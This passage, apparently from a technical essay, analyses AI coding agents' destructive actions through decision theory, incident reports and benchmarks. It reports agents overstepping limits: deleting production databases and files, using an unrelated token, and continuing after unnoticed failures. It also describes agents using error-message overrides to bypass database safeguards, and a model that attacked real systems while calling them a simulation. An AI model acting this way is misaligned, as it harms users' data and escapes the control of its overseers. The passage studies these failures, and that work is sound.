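An agent may lose track of such a list even if the user provides it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, one cause was that the model hadn't followed an instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, for example when the surrounding program condensed a long session. The goal should therefore come from the user, since the agent may no longer be working towards all of it.

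### Looking before acting

In the laptop example, the command that deletes a folder does the same thing every time, so the uncertainty comes from what the agent doesn't know. The agent can't tell from the name whether the folder holds the only copy of the photos.

The agent can still assign probabilities to what it doesn't know when it compares actions. If one in ten folders like this holds the only copy of some data, deleting it carries a 10% risk of losing that data. But the agent can look inside a folder before deleting it, whereas it can't know in advance whether a gripper will slip.

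Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, restate a rule for when this is worthwhile, which Ronald Howard published in 1966. Let I be what the agent knows now and Iₑ what it would know after a check e that costs c(e). Let V(I) be the expected value of the decision it would make with knowledge I. The agent should choose the check with the highest value of

E[V(Iₑ)] − c(e)

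Acting immediately counts as a check that costs nothing and reveals nothing. Suppose the agent can compare the folder with your main photo library in one minute:

| What the agent does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder immediately | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
| Sorts through the downloads | 20 |
| Compares the folders, then chooses | 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 |

The comparison saves 17 minutes on average. It is worth making whenever the chance that the folder holds the only copy is between about 0.2% and 95%. Outside that range, the result is too unlikely to change what the agent does.

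In a nominal-outcome planner's model, deleting the folder has only one result, the removal of a spare copy. Making the comparison first would therefore lengthen the plan without providing any information. All-outcomes determinization and replanning don't help here, just as they didn't in the roof example.

Hindsight optimization can also fail here, because it plans as if the future were known. If printing the date took half a minute, a planner using this method would print the date instead of comparing the folders, because it assumes that the folder's contents will be known after either action.

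Language-model agents often gather information before they act. In the tests in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), frontier models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mostly moved, though some scanned and measured much more than others. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Neither result shows that the agents gathered information at the right moments.

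*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents miss by rebuilding 96 reported incidents as offline simulations. Nearly all had a matching version that lacked only the hazard the report blamed. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. On a subset, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused the harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

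To find out why, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, returned to the first harmful step, and had the model choose again with one thing changed. In 53 runs (about a quarter), a warning about the hazard at least halved the rate of harm whether it came early or just before the step, which suggests that the model hadn't noticed the danger. In another 42 (about a fifth), the model usually took the harmful step even when warned just before it, so more information would probably not have helped.

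Having the information wasn't enough to prevent harm either. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard but never named it as a danger before acting.

Wang and colleagues also experimented on the simulations where each model failed most often. When a safe way to finish the task existed but the task didn't mention it, the models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of runs. Mentioning it reduced the rate to between 17% and 60%. For the fourth step of the procedure, therefore, a safer action has to exist and the agent has to know about it.

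*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that common benchmarks discourage checking. AgentBench, for example, compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that looks it up. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses some for checks may run out. Under such scoring, checking can lower an agent's score, while avoiding harm improves it only if the harm would also have prevented the agent from finishing.

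The proposed remedy is for the agent to pause before any action whose requirements it hasn't met. If the agent can't confirm required information, it makes one limited check, then either continues or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The agent remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where it was allowed to act, so the pauses also interfered with some legitimate work.

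### Irreversible actions and dead ends

An action that nobody can undo is not necessarily a dead end, and an action that somebody can undo may still be ruinous:

| | Can be undone | Can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Renaming a file | Sending an email that the user asked for |
| Great harm | Taking an online shop offline for a day | Deleting the only copy of the photos |

Irreversible actions are a good place to start when you look for dead ends, but you have to check each one against the goal. Sending the email is permanent, but it isn't a dead end because it is the goal. One command can bring the shop back online, but the day's sales are lost.

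Anthropic's study gives some idea of how common irreversible actions are. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a model's request to do something, such as run a command or send a message. Claude classified each call and judged that 0.8% were irreversible (for example, an email to a customer). It also judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

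These figures have several limits. Claude saw the instructions and conversation that came before each call, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls into sessions, so the figures don't show how an agent's actions added up. For privacy reasons, Anthropic also couldn't check the underlying data by hand. In validation, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The sample covers only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and it mixes real work with safety tests that Anthropic couldn't reliably separate out. Agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, also count for more.

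Claude could also judge a call only by what its context showed. A command that runs a program's tests seems harmless if nothing in the conversation shows that the tests overwrite a live database.

### Why a small share still matters

An agent takes many actions in a long task. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − 0.992ⁿ

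This gives 55% for 100 actions and 98% for 500.

Real actions aren't independent. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that summarizes documents may never do anything permanent. Suppose every agent takes 100 actions, and one agent in ten takes irreversible actions at a rate of 8%, while the others take none. The overall share is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of the agents do anything irreversible. The average is a poor predictor for a particular agent, so judging one requires looking at its tools.

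An environment can be probabilistically interesting even if only a very small share of its actions are irreversible. Little and Thiébaux's condition requires only one avoidable dead end, and a task with 499 harmless actions can have one. The size of the loss depends on what the irreversible action destroys. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, and one in 100 of those destroys something the user wanted kept. A task with 500 actions then has a 4% chance of such a loss, and the chance of at least one over 25 such tasks is 63%.

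A large share of permanent actions doesn't make an environment interesting either. If an agent only prints receipts, all its actions are permanent, but a wrong receipt wastes only a piece of paper.

If irreversible actions are rare, precautions can take little time. A task with 500 actions has four irreversible ones on average, so checking each for a minute would take four minutes. But somebody has to recognize those four, and people are less often involved in complex work. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

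### What incident reports can tell you

Several research groups have collected reports of agents causing harm. Wang and colleagues considered 199 incidents suitable for replication. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. The catalogues overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

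None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Kumar and colleagues stress that their registry samples public disclosures. Wang and colleagues' count of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have made mistakes more often, or more people may have been using them or reporting their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

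*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a list by the security company Cyera, needs more caution. It narrows 7,246 records to 344 cases, 188 of them without an attacker. A Claude model did the initial sorting, and the researchers reviewed the results. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188. The list is more useful as a guide to original reports than as a source of counts. Many of those reports are complaints that users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The list also includes outages and runaway bills, which may be very expensive even if someone can stop them at any time.

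Incident reports are most useful for listing possible outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' 72 cases of real harm, the most common cause (23 cases) was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder, database or recipient. Another 21 cases involved a powerful action that a human organization would have limited or required someone to confirm. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases). The list of outcomes for every destructive action should therefore include the possibility that the command succeeds but on the wrong target.

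The reports are less helpful for identifying dead ends. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record whether each event was reversible, but too few sources gave this information. Zhong and colleagues could do so for some of their cases, of which 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took the user considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the 40% is likely too high for agents' mistakes in general.

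Zhong and colleagues also found that in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This is a problem for replanning, because an agent can't replan after a surprise it hasn't noticed, even if the damage would have been easy to repair at that point.

You can estimate probabilities by running the agent repeatedly in a safe copy of its environment, which must closely resemble the original. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. A model's good record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe in your environment.

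Trial runs also reveal little about rare failures. If 15 runs cause no harm, the 95% upper bound that Wang and colleagues use still puts the true rate of harm as high as 20%. After 30 harmless runs, the bound is 11%. In the laptop example, the safer action is no longer worthwhile if the risk is below 4%, and showing that would take about 90 harmless runs. If the possible loss were 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, you would need about 3,800. When a loss is rare but serious, taking the precaution is often easier than running enough trials to find out whether you need it.

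## Are shells and file systems probabilistically interesting?

A shell is a program that runs typed commands to do things like list a folder, run a test or delete a file. Coding agents do most of their work through one. Most shell commands can fail without doing lasting damage, but a few can permanently destroy files, and an agent may use one of those for a routine task like clearing a temporary folder.

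### Sorting the commands

Suppose the goal is to finish a programming task without losing any of the user's work. The table applies the procedure's second and third steps to common actions.

| Action | What can go wrong | Way back | Dead end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Wrong or missing file | Try again | No |
| Building and testing | Errors | Fix the problem and run it again | Only if the build or test changes files you need |
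| Editing under version control | A bad edit | Restore the last saved version | Only for work you haven't saved there |
| Deleting or overwriting | Wrong target, or the only copy | A backup, if you have one | Possible |
| Moving to another disk | Incomplete copy | The original, if it still exists | Possible |
| Rewriting Git history | Saved versions disappear from view | Git's internal records, for a while | Possible |

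*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It includes instructions that let an agent edit files and run tests freely, but require it to ask before it deletes files, discards unsaved changes or replaces the history of a shared project.

Building and testing are less safe than they look, because a short command can start a long chain of others. Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a style check or a data migration, also deletes source files or overwrites settings. In the hardest versions, the text of the command gives almost no hint that it will do such damage.

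Moving a file within a disk usually changes only the record of where the file is. Moving it to another disk means copying it and then deleting the original. If an agent does this with two commands and doesn't notice that the copy is incomplete, the second command destroys whatever wasn't copied.

Git, the version control system that most programmers use, stores a snapshot of a project whenever the user makes a "commit", and commits are hard to lose. In one benchmark task in *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), an agent must find changes that have vanished from a personal website, and the agents soon found the missing commit in Git's log of recent activity. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) had to hide the official fix for each bug from the agents it tested. Deleting the names that pointed to the fix left it readable in Git's database, and only a cleanup command physically removed it. Commits lost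 by rewriting history are therefore unrecoverable only after such a cleanup, or if something damages the database itself, although the recovery experiments in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) show that simple undo procedures have limits.

Uncommitted work has much less protection. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the commands that discard it, including `git reset --hard`, `git checkout .` and `git clean -f`. The list of harmless commands looks very similar. `git reset --soft` keeps the work, and `git clean -n` only shows what `git clean -f` would delete. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that Git also doesn't protect files the user never added, or settings files the user told it to ignore.

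### How a command deletes the wrong files

Deleting a file in a desktop file manager usually moves it to the recycle bin. The standard shell commands for deleting files bypass the bin and remove the file's entry immediately. On an older hard disk, the contents stay in place until something overwrites them, so recovery software may still find them. On most solid-state drives, the operating system also uses a command called TRIM to mark the file's blocks as free, and the drive then erases them.

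The shell also rewrites a command before running it. It replaces each variable with its value, each wildcard with a list of matching files, and a tilde with the path of the user's home folder. Take this command, which deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in the variable DIR:

`rm -rf "$DIR"/*`

If DIR holds `/tmp/cache`, the command empties the cache. If DIR is unset, the shell puts nothing in its place, and the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything it can reach. Linux's version of `rm` won't delete the top-level folder `/`, but the shell has already turned `/*` into a list of the folders inside `/`, so that protection doesn't apply.

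The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes such a case from July 19, 2026. Udaya Kumar P L was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The agent wrote a deletion command that started a second shell, where a variable was supposed to hold the folder's name. Because of a quoting mistake, the first shell filled in the variable too early, while it was still empty. The command ran in a Linux system inside Windows that had access to the Windows drives, so the deletion spread to them too.

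Claude Code noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, but a safety filter blocked it twice. Udaya shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The drive had already erased the deleted data, and the organization lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

A single character can have a similar effect. `rm *.log` deletes the log files in a folder, while `rm * .log`, with an extra space, deletes every ordinary file there. Willison (2025) quotes a command that Claude Code ran on a user's Mac, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but the last is the user's home folder. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the command also deleted the stored passwords that Claude Code needed to contact its servers. Without them, the agent couldn't have replanned even if a good plan had existed.

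You can catch all of these mistakes by first running the same command with `echo` in place of `rm -rf`, which prints the targets without deleting them. This doesn't reliably reveal links, which look like ordinary files or folders but point somewhere else on the disk. Deleting the link itself is harmless, but a program that follows the link and deletes what it points to destroys the original files.

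### The deletion of 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted that the developer later deleted the post. The press coverage relies on that post, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. It finished most of its tasks without trouble. One remaining task was to rebuild a test environment that mirrored the project in a separate folder. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy.

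Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next:

1. The agent found that the project's existing script couldn't update the mirror in place.
2. It wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.
3. The mirror contained 614 junctions, a type of Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder. Many of the folders in the "copy" were really doors into the live project.
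4. The script left the junctions themselves alone but went through them and deleted the files on the other side.
5. It logged 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 were files in the old mirror, and the developer identified the rest as live files.

The script also deleted parts of the project's Git database, so the developer couldn't restore the files from the local history, and there was no up-to-date copy on another server. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, "I broke something", but by then the script had finished. It had deleted more than 450 live files a second, so nobody could have stopped it in time to save much.

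The nominal outcome was that deleting the mirror would delete only the mirror. The agent ignored the possibility that folders inside it led elsewhere. At least two safer actions would still have reached the goal. The agent could have built the new mirror in a new folder and left the old one alone, which needed only disk space. It could also have searched the old mirror for links and removed those first. Windows can list the links under a folder with one command, which would probably have taken seconds on a folder of this size. The list would have included 614 junctions, so the agent could hardly have overlooked them.

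Asking the developer for permission to delete the old test copy might not have helped. Deleting it is a normal part of rebuilding a test copy, and the developer may not have remembered the junctions either.

On November 4, 2026, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor. Claude had no backup, so it couldn't undo the mistake. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files, but only because the file-sharing service Dropbox kept older versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

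### What checking for links is worth

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder containing an old test copy. There is a 1% chance that the folder links to live data, which took 200 hours to produce and has no backup. Checking for links takes a minute. If the agent finds one, removing the folder safely takes another ten minutes.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder immediately | 0.01 × 200 hours = 2 hours |
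| Checks first | 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 minutes |

The check is worthwhile if at least about one such folder in 12,000 links to live data. It would still be worthwhile if it missed one dangerous folder in ten, because the expected time lost would rise only to about 13 minutes, far below two hours.

A nominal-outcome planner skips the check. Like the courier, it learns slowly from experience, because it has an 82% chance of deleting 20 such folders in a row without an accident.

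The 200 hours are the value of the data the link points to. The folder itself is worth nothing, since the agent is supposed to delete it. Judging the risk of a deletion by the value of its intended target is therefore a mistake. Deleting a worthless temporary folder can be as dangerous as deleting an important one if both are on a disk full of irreplaceable files.

### Errors that look like success

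In the September case, the agent misinterpreted what was in the folder. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, destroyed files because it didn't detect that an earlier step had failed. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database records product manager Anuraag Gupta's report that the command to create a new folder failed and the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

When you move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Slashdot reported that each file the agent moved therefore replaced the one before it, and only the last survived. The first failure was harmless. If the agent had listed the new folder before moving anything into it, it could have tried again, and the retry formula would have applied. It reached a dead end because it assumed the previous step had worked and took the next one.

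A better-documented case involves Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user's report, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, includes logs from July 28, 2026. The agent had finished converting a spreadsheet and tried to delete one temporary folder. Windows parsed the quotation marks in the command incorrectly, so the deletion spread to the whole drive and removed about 210,000 items in 40 seconds. The command ended with an error because some files were in use. The agent interpreted the error as a failed cleanup, although the error messages listed folders unrelated to the task.

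In its reply, Cursor confirmed that this type of command can end up deleting from the top of the drive and said it was already tracking the problem. Another user reported losing the C: drive to the same flaw in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*.

This command, like one with a misspelled file name, may have been almost certain to go wrong, and running it again would only have done more damage.

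*QuoteBench* (2026) tests how well language models handle quotation marks, wildcards and awkward file names. Its 56 tasks in the Bash shell cover 14 types of operation, each with one harmless version and three hazardous ones. Between 23% and 47% of the commands that failed still reported success. An agent that replans only when a command returns an error would miss those failures and build its next steps on them. The benchmark doesn't cover Windows shells, where the Cursor and Gemini losses happened.

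Replanning can also cause the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that made an error during a backup. The agent planned for only one outcome when it tried to undo the error by deleting the temporary backup, but it mistook the user's home folder for that backup and deleted the home folder instead.

### Benchmarks for destructive commands

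Incident reports can't show how often agents do such things. Several 2026 benchmarks come closer, though they measure somewhat different kinds of behaviour.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents do things the user didn't ask for. Every task can be finished without exceeding the request, so a safer action always exists. The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four agents and six underlying models, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). In one scenario, three of the four agents destroyed an old settings file, `.env.old`. Such files often contain passwords that exist nowhere else in the project.

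In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to do when the prompt stated those limits, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt didn't. The 17.1% figure is probably more relevant to ordinary use, because users rarely state such limits. It is less precise than it looks, though, since the reported p-value of 0.00024 implies that the whole difference came from 13 of about 76 scenarios. It also isn't a rate of data loss, because exceeding a request isn't always destructive.

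*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies "harmful success", where a coding agent completes its task but does damage on the way. It has 150 test cases based on 97 tasks. About 51% of the cases involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, 58% involve files outside the task's scope, and many involve both. In one example, the agent's script erases the earlier entries in a log file. The researchers selected the 150 highest-scoring candidates, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

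*InfraBench* (2026) reports a much lower count in tasks about running computer infrastructure. Reviewers flagged 27 risky actions in the action logs from 515 trials, but only three were destructive file operations. Most of the others were attempts to find out how the benchmark graded the agent. The true number of destructive operations could be higher, because the reviewers didn't keep a complete record of which actions they had checked.

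### Why ordinary coding benchmarks rarely punish a bad deletion

Coding benchmarks usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and discard the container afterwards. The agent typically has to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded.

An agent working in a container can reach a dead end. If it deleted the Git database before finding the lost commit in the website task, it could not finish. But it would lose only that attempt, because the next one starts with a fresh container. Damage also lowers the score only if it affects something the tests check. A container has no family photos or unfinished work from last week, and deleting a file that no test uses does not change the score.

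Such benchmarks therefore mostly reward nominal-outcome planning because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argued, checks use up steps and hardly improve the score. *VeriHarm-Bench* supports this, since its agents can do damage while completing tasks whose instructions and tests the researchers left unchanged. Developers also train agents on tasks of this kind, so agents may plausibly learn habits that work well in a container and carry them over to real computers. Testing this directly would require training otherwise identical agents with and without a penalty for unnecessary damage.

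The overview in *ShellBench* (2026) shows that most benchmarks that grade safety test whether an agent resists an attacker or follows a stated policy. The September case was a different kind of failure, because there was no attacker and the agent didn't realize that it was breaking the rule about changing only the test copy.

### Containers and personal computers

Planning for one outcome is usually enough in a disposable container. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes and a bad deletion ruins 1% of attempts, after which the agent starts again. By the retry formula, the expected time is 20/0.99, or about 20.2 minutes. The risk adds about 12 seconds, so a one-minute check takes more time than it saves. A single attempt may have an avoidable dead end, but the user's problem doesn't, because the agent can try again.

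But the container has to actually be disposable. If it has write access to a folder on the user's computer, a deletion can reach that folder, as it reached the Windows drives in Bengaluru. An agent that can publish code from inside a container can also overwrite the history of a shared project, and discarding the container won't restore it.

A user's machine is probabilistically interesting whenever it holds work that isn't backed up somewhere the agent can't reach. Windows users have less protection than others. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, doesn't work on Windows without the Linux subsystem, and in its reply Cursor says that its terminal has no sandbox there either. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports asking OpenAI's Codex to delete unnecessary project files and losing about 700 GB from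 the C: drive.

Even on such a machine, an agent can read, build, test and edit committed files as if each step will work. It should check before it deletes a folder and its contents, overwrites a file, or discards uncommitted changes, because a minute of checking can save weeks of work. It should test deletion scripts only in a container. In August 2026, Claude tested the safeguards of a new cleanup script on developer Sebastien Guillemot's own computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the test deleted 700 GB of data and a week's work.

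## Are production databases and cloud systems probabilistically interesting?

Programmers call a system "production" when real users depend on it. They usually keep a separate copy, called "test" or "staging", for trying out changes, and agents often have access to both. Production systems tend to be better protected than personal computers, since databases and cloud services offer backups, previews and undo periods. But one command can destroy much more than on a laptop, sometimes including the backups.

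### What makes a change final

A database lets you group several changes into a transaction. You can roll the transaction back, which returns the database to its earlier state, but only until you commit it. Suppose an agent has to delete 40 expired test accounts. It opens a transaction and runs the deletion, and the database reports 40,000 deleted accounts. Because the agent hasn't committed yet, it can roll back, correct its command and try again, so the mistake wastes a few seconds.

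The possible dead end is therefore at the commit, and the agent can check the result of the deletion before committing. However, many database tools commit each command automatically unless the user opens a transaction. Some commands, such as the one that deletes an entire database in PostgreSQL, don't work inside a transaction.

After a commit, recovering the data usually depends on copies. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong accounts at 5 p.m. and the last snapshot dates from 2 a.m. Restoring the snapshot brings the accounts back but discards 15 hours of other people's changes. Railway, a cloud hosting company, also offers point-in-time recovery, which archives a log of every change. A user can then restore the database as it was at 4:59 p.m., but only if the feature was already on.

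Many databases also have replicas, which are live copies on other machines. A replica can take over if a machine breaks, but it copies deletions like any other change, often within seconds. Copies in several regions can have the same weakness. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. Replication across regions didn't stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

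### Deleting many resources at once

Terraform, a tool for creating and managing servers, networks and databases in the cloud, lists everything it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The command looks the same whether the list contains three spare servers or a company's entire system.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, developer Alexey Grigorev explains how this went wrong on February 26, 2026. He was working on a new computer and using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The computer didn't have Terraform's state file, which records existing resources, so Terraform began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from his old computer for comparison.

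The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an old one. It then ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. But the restored state file described a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automatic snapshots.

The nominal outcome was that the list contained only duplicates. Terraform can print what it would destroy without destroying anything, so the agent could have checked this quickly. Keeping the two projects in separate setups would also have prevented the command from deleting the course platform. Claude had recommended that earlier, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

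### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with mismatched credentials.
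2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API didn't ask for confirmation.
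5. The volume belonged to production. The database disappeared, and so did the backups that PocketOS could see.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's message of April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms on Railway's behalf that PocketOS got everything back. The two companies describe the causes differently, though:

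| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or type of action | The token covered the whole account, although narrower ones existed |
| Backups | They were on the deleted volume | They looked unavailable, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |
| Undo period | The API had none | The API had none, but the dashboard allowed 48 hours |

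Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice of token clear. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion no matter how the agent had reasoned.

Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. Railway's *Backups* documentation said that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who wanted to recover data, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The disaster backups saved PocketOS, but a user reading this advice could not have counted on them.

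The deletion led to a dead end if the goal included serving Saturday's customers, but not if the goal was only to keep the data, which PocketOS recovered after three days. In either case, the agent could have left the volume alone and asked Crane about the credentials, which would have kept the staging task achievable. The task was therefore probabilistically interesting on the information available at the time.

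The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the outcome this agent said it had assumed is a typical nominal outcome.

Railway now delays deletions through the API for 48 hours as well, which can make a deletion that worked look like it failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user called meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. Repeating it did no harm, but an agent that made the same mistake might try a more drastic command.

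The delay also doesn't cover deletions inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had dropped a schema asked for a rescue like the one PocketOS received. The reply described the two cases as very different, because Railway's safeguards were for the deletion of a volume. Dropping a schema can therefore be harder to undo than deleting the whole volume, even though it destroys less.

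### Mistaking a live system for a test

The PocketOS agent treated a production volume as if it belonged to staging. Unlike a slipping gripper or a failed command, this kind of mistake involves one hidden fact that affects everything the agent does. If an agent runs 50 commands on what it thinks is a test copy but is really the live system, all 50 affect real users. Most commands work the same way on both, so an hour without problems is hardly evidence that the system is a test copy.

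In one case, a command turned this mistake into a deletion. Prisma, a database tool, changes a database's structure through a series of steps called migrations. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a disposable "shadow" database, which they wipe without asking for confirmation. Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a live database as the shadow database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to July 28, 2026.

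*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected an AI agent directly to a live database and let it fix problems on its own. Within about ten minutes, the agent had reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Twenty tables came back empty, and two didn't come back at all because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of its contents from backups and other sources.

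The agent ran the command just to compare two versions of the database's structure. Checking the address against the live database's would have revealed the mistake.

Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) describes a related case in which an agent set out to change one field but deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. Madden, who writes for Prisma's makers, notes that when older database tools refuse a dangerous command, their error messages often name the option that overrides the refusal. An agent that replans after every error can then try that option, bypassing the safeguard that was supposed to stop it.

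Prisma 8 doesn't use a shadow database. It also records the version of each database's structure and refuses to run a migration planned for a different version. This catches many wrong addresses, but not a mix-up between a live database and a test copy with the same structure.

### When the evidence points to a live system

Some agents continue after they have seen signs that a system is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

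Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. During the run, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as models mistaking real targets for part of the exercise, but its later tests made that explanation less convincing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of output from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly described new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

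Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When given stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before.

In one follow-up conversation, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. Neither estimate justified continuing. At 5%, stopping is worthwhile if an attack on a real system would do more than 20 times as much harm as leaving the exercise unfinished. At 1%, the attack would have to do more than 100 times as much harm, which an attack on a public software repository could easily do.

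The model's nominal outcome was therefore "This is only a test." If the model had assigned a test the higher probability, its planning would resemble single-outcome determinization. Its behavior suggests a process closer to all-outcomes determinization, in which the planner assumes whichever outcome suits its plan. The plan was acceptable only in a simulation, and the model treated most of the evidence as signs of one.

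Clear information did change the model's behaviour. When a line stated that the server was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder not to touch outside systems stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. A warning at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches a dangerous command.

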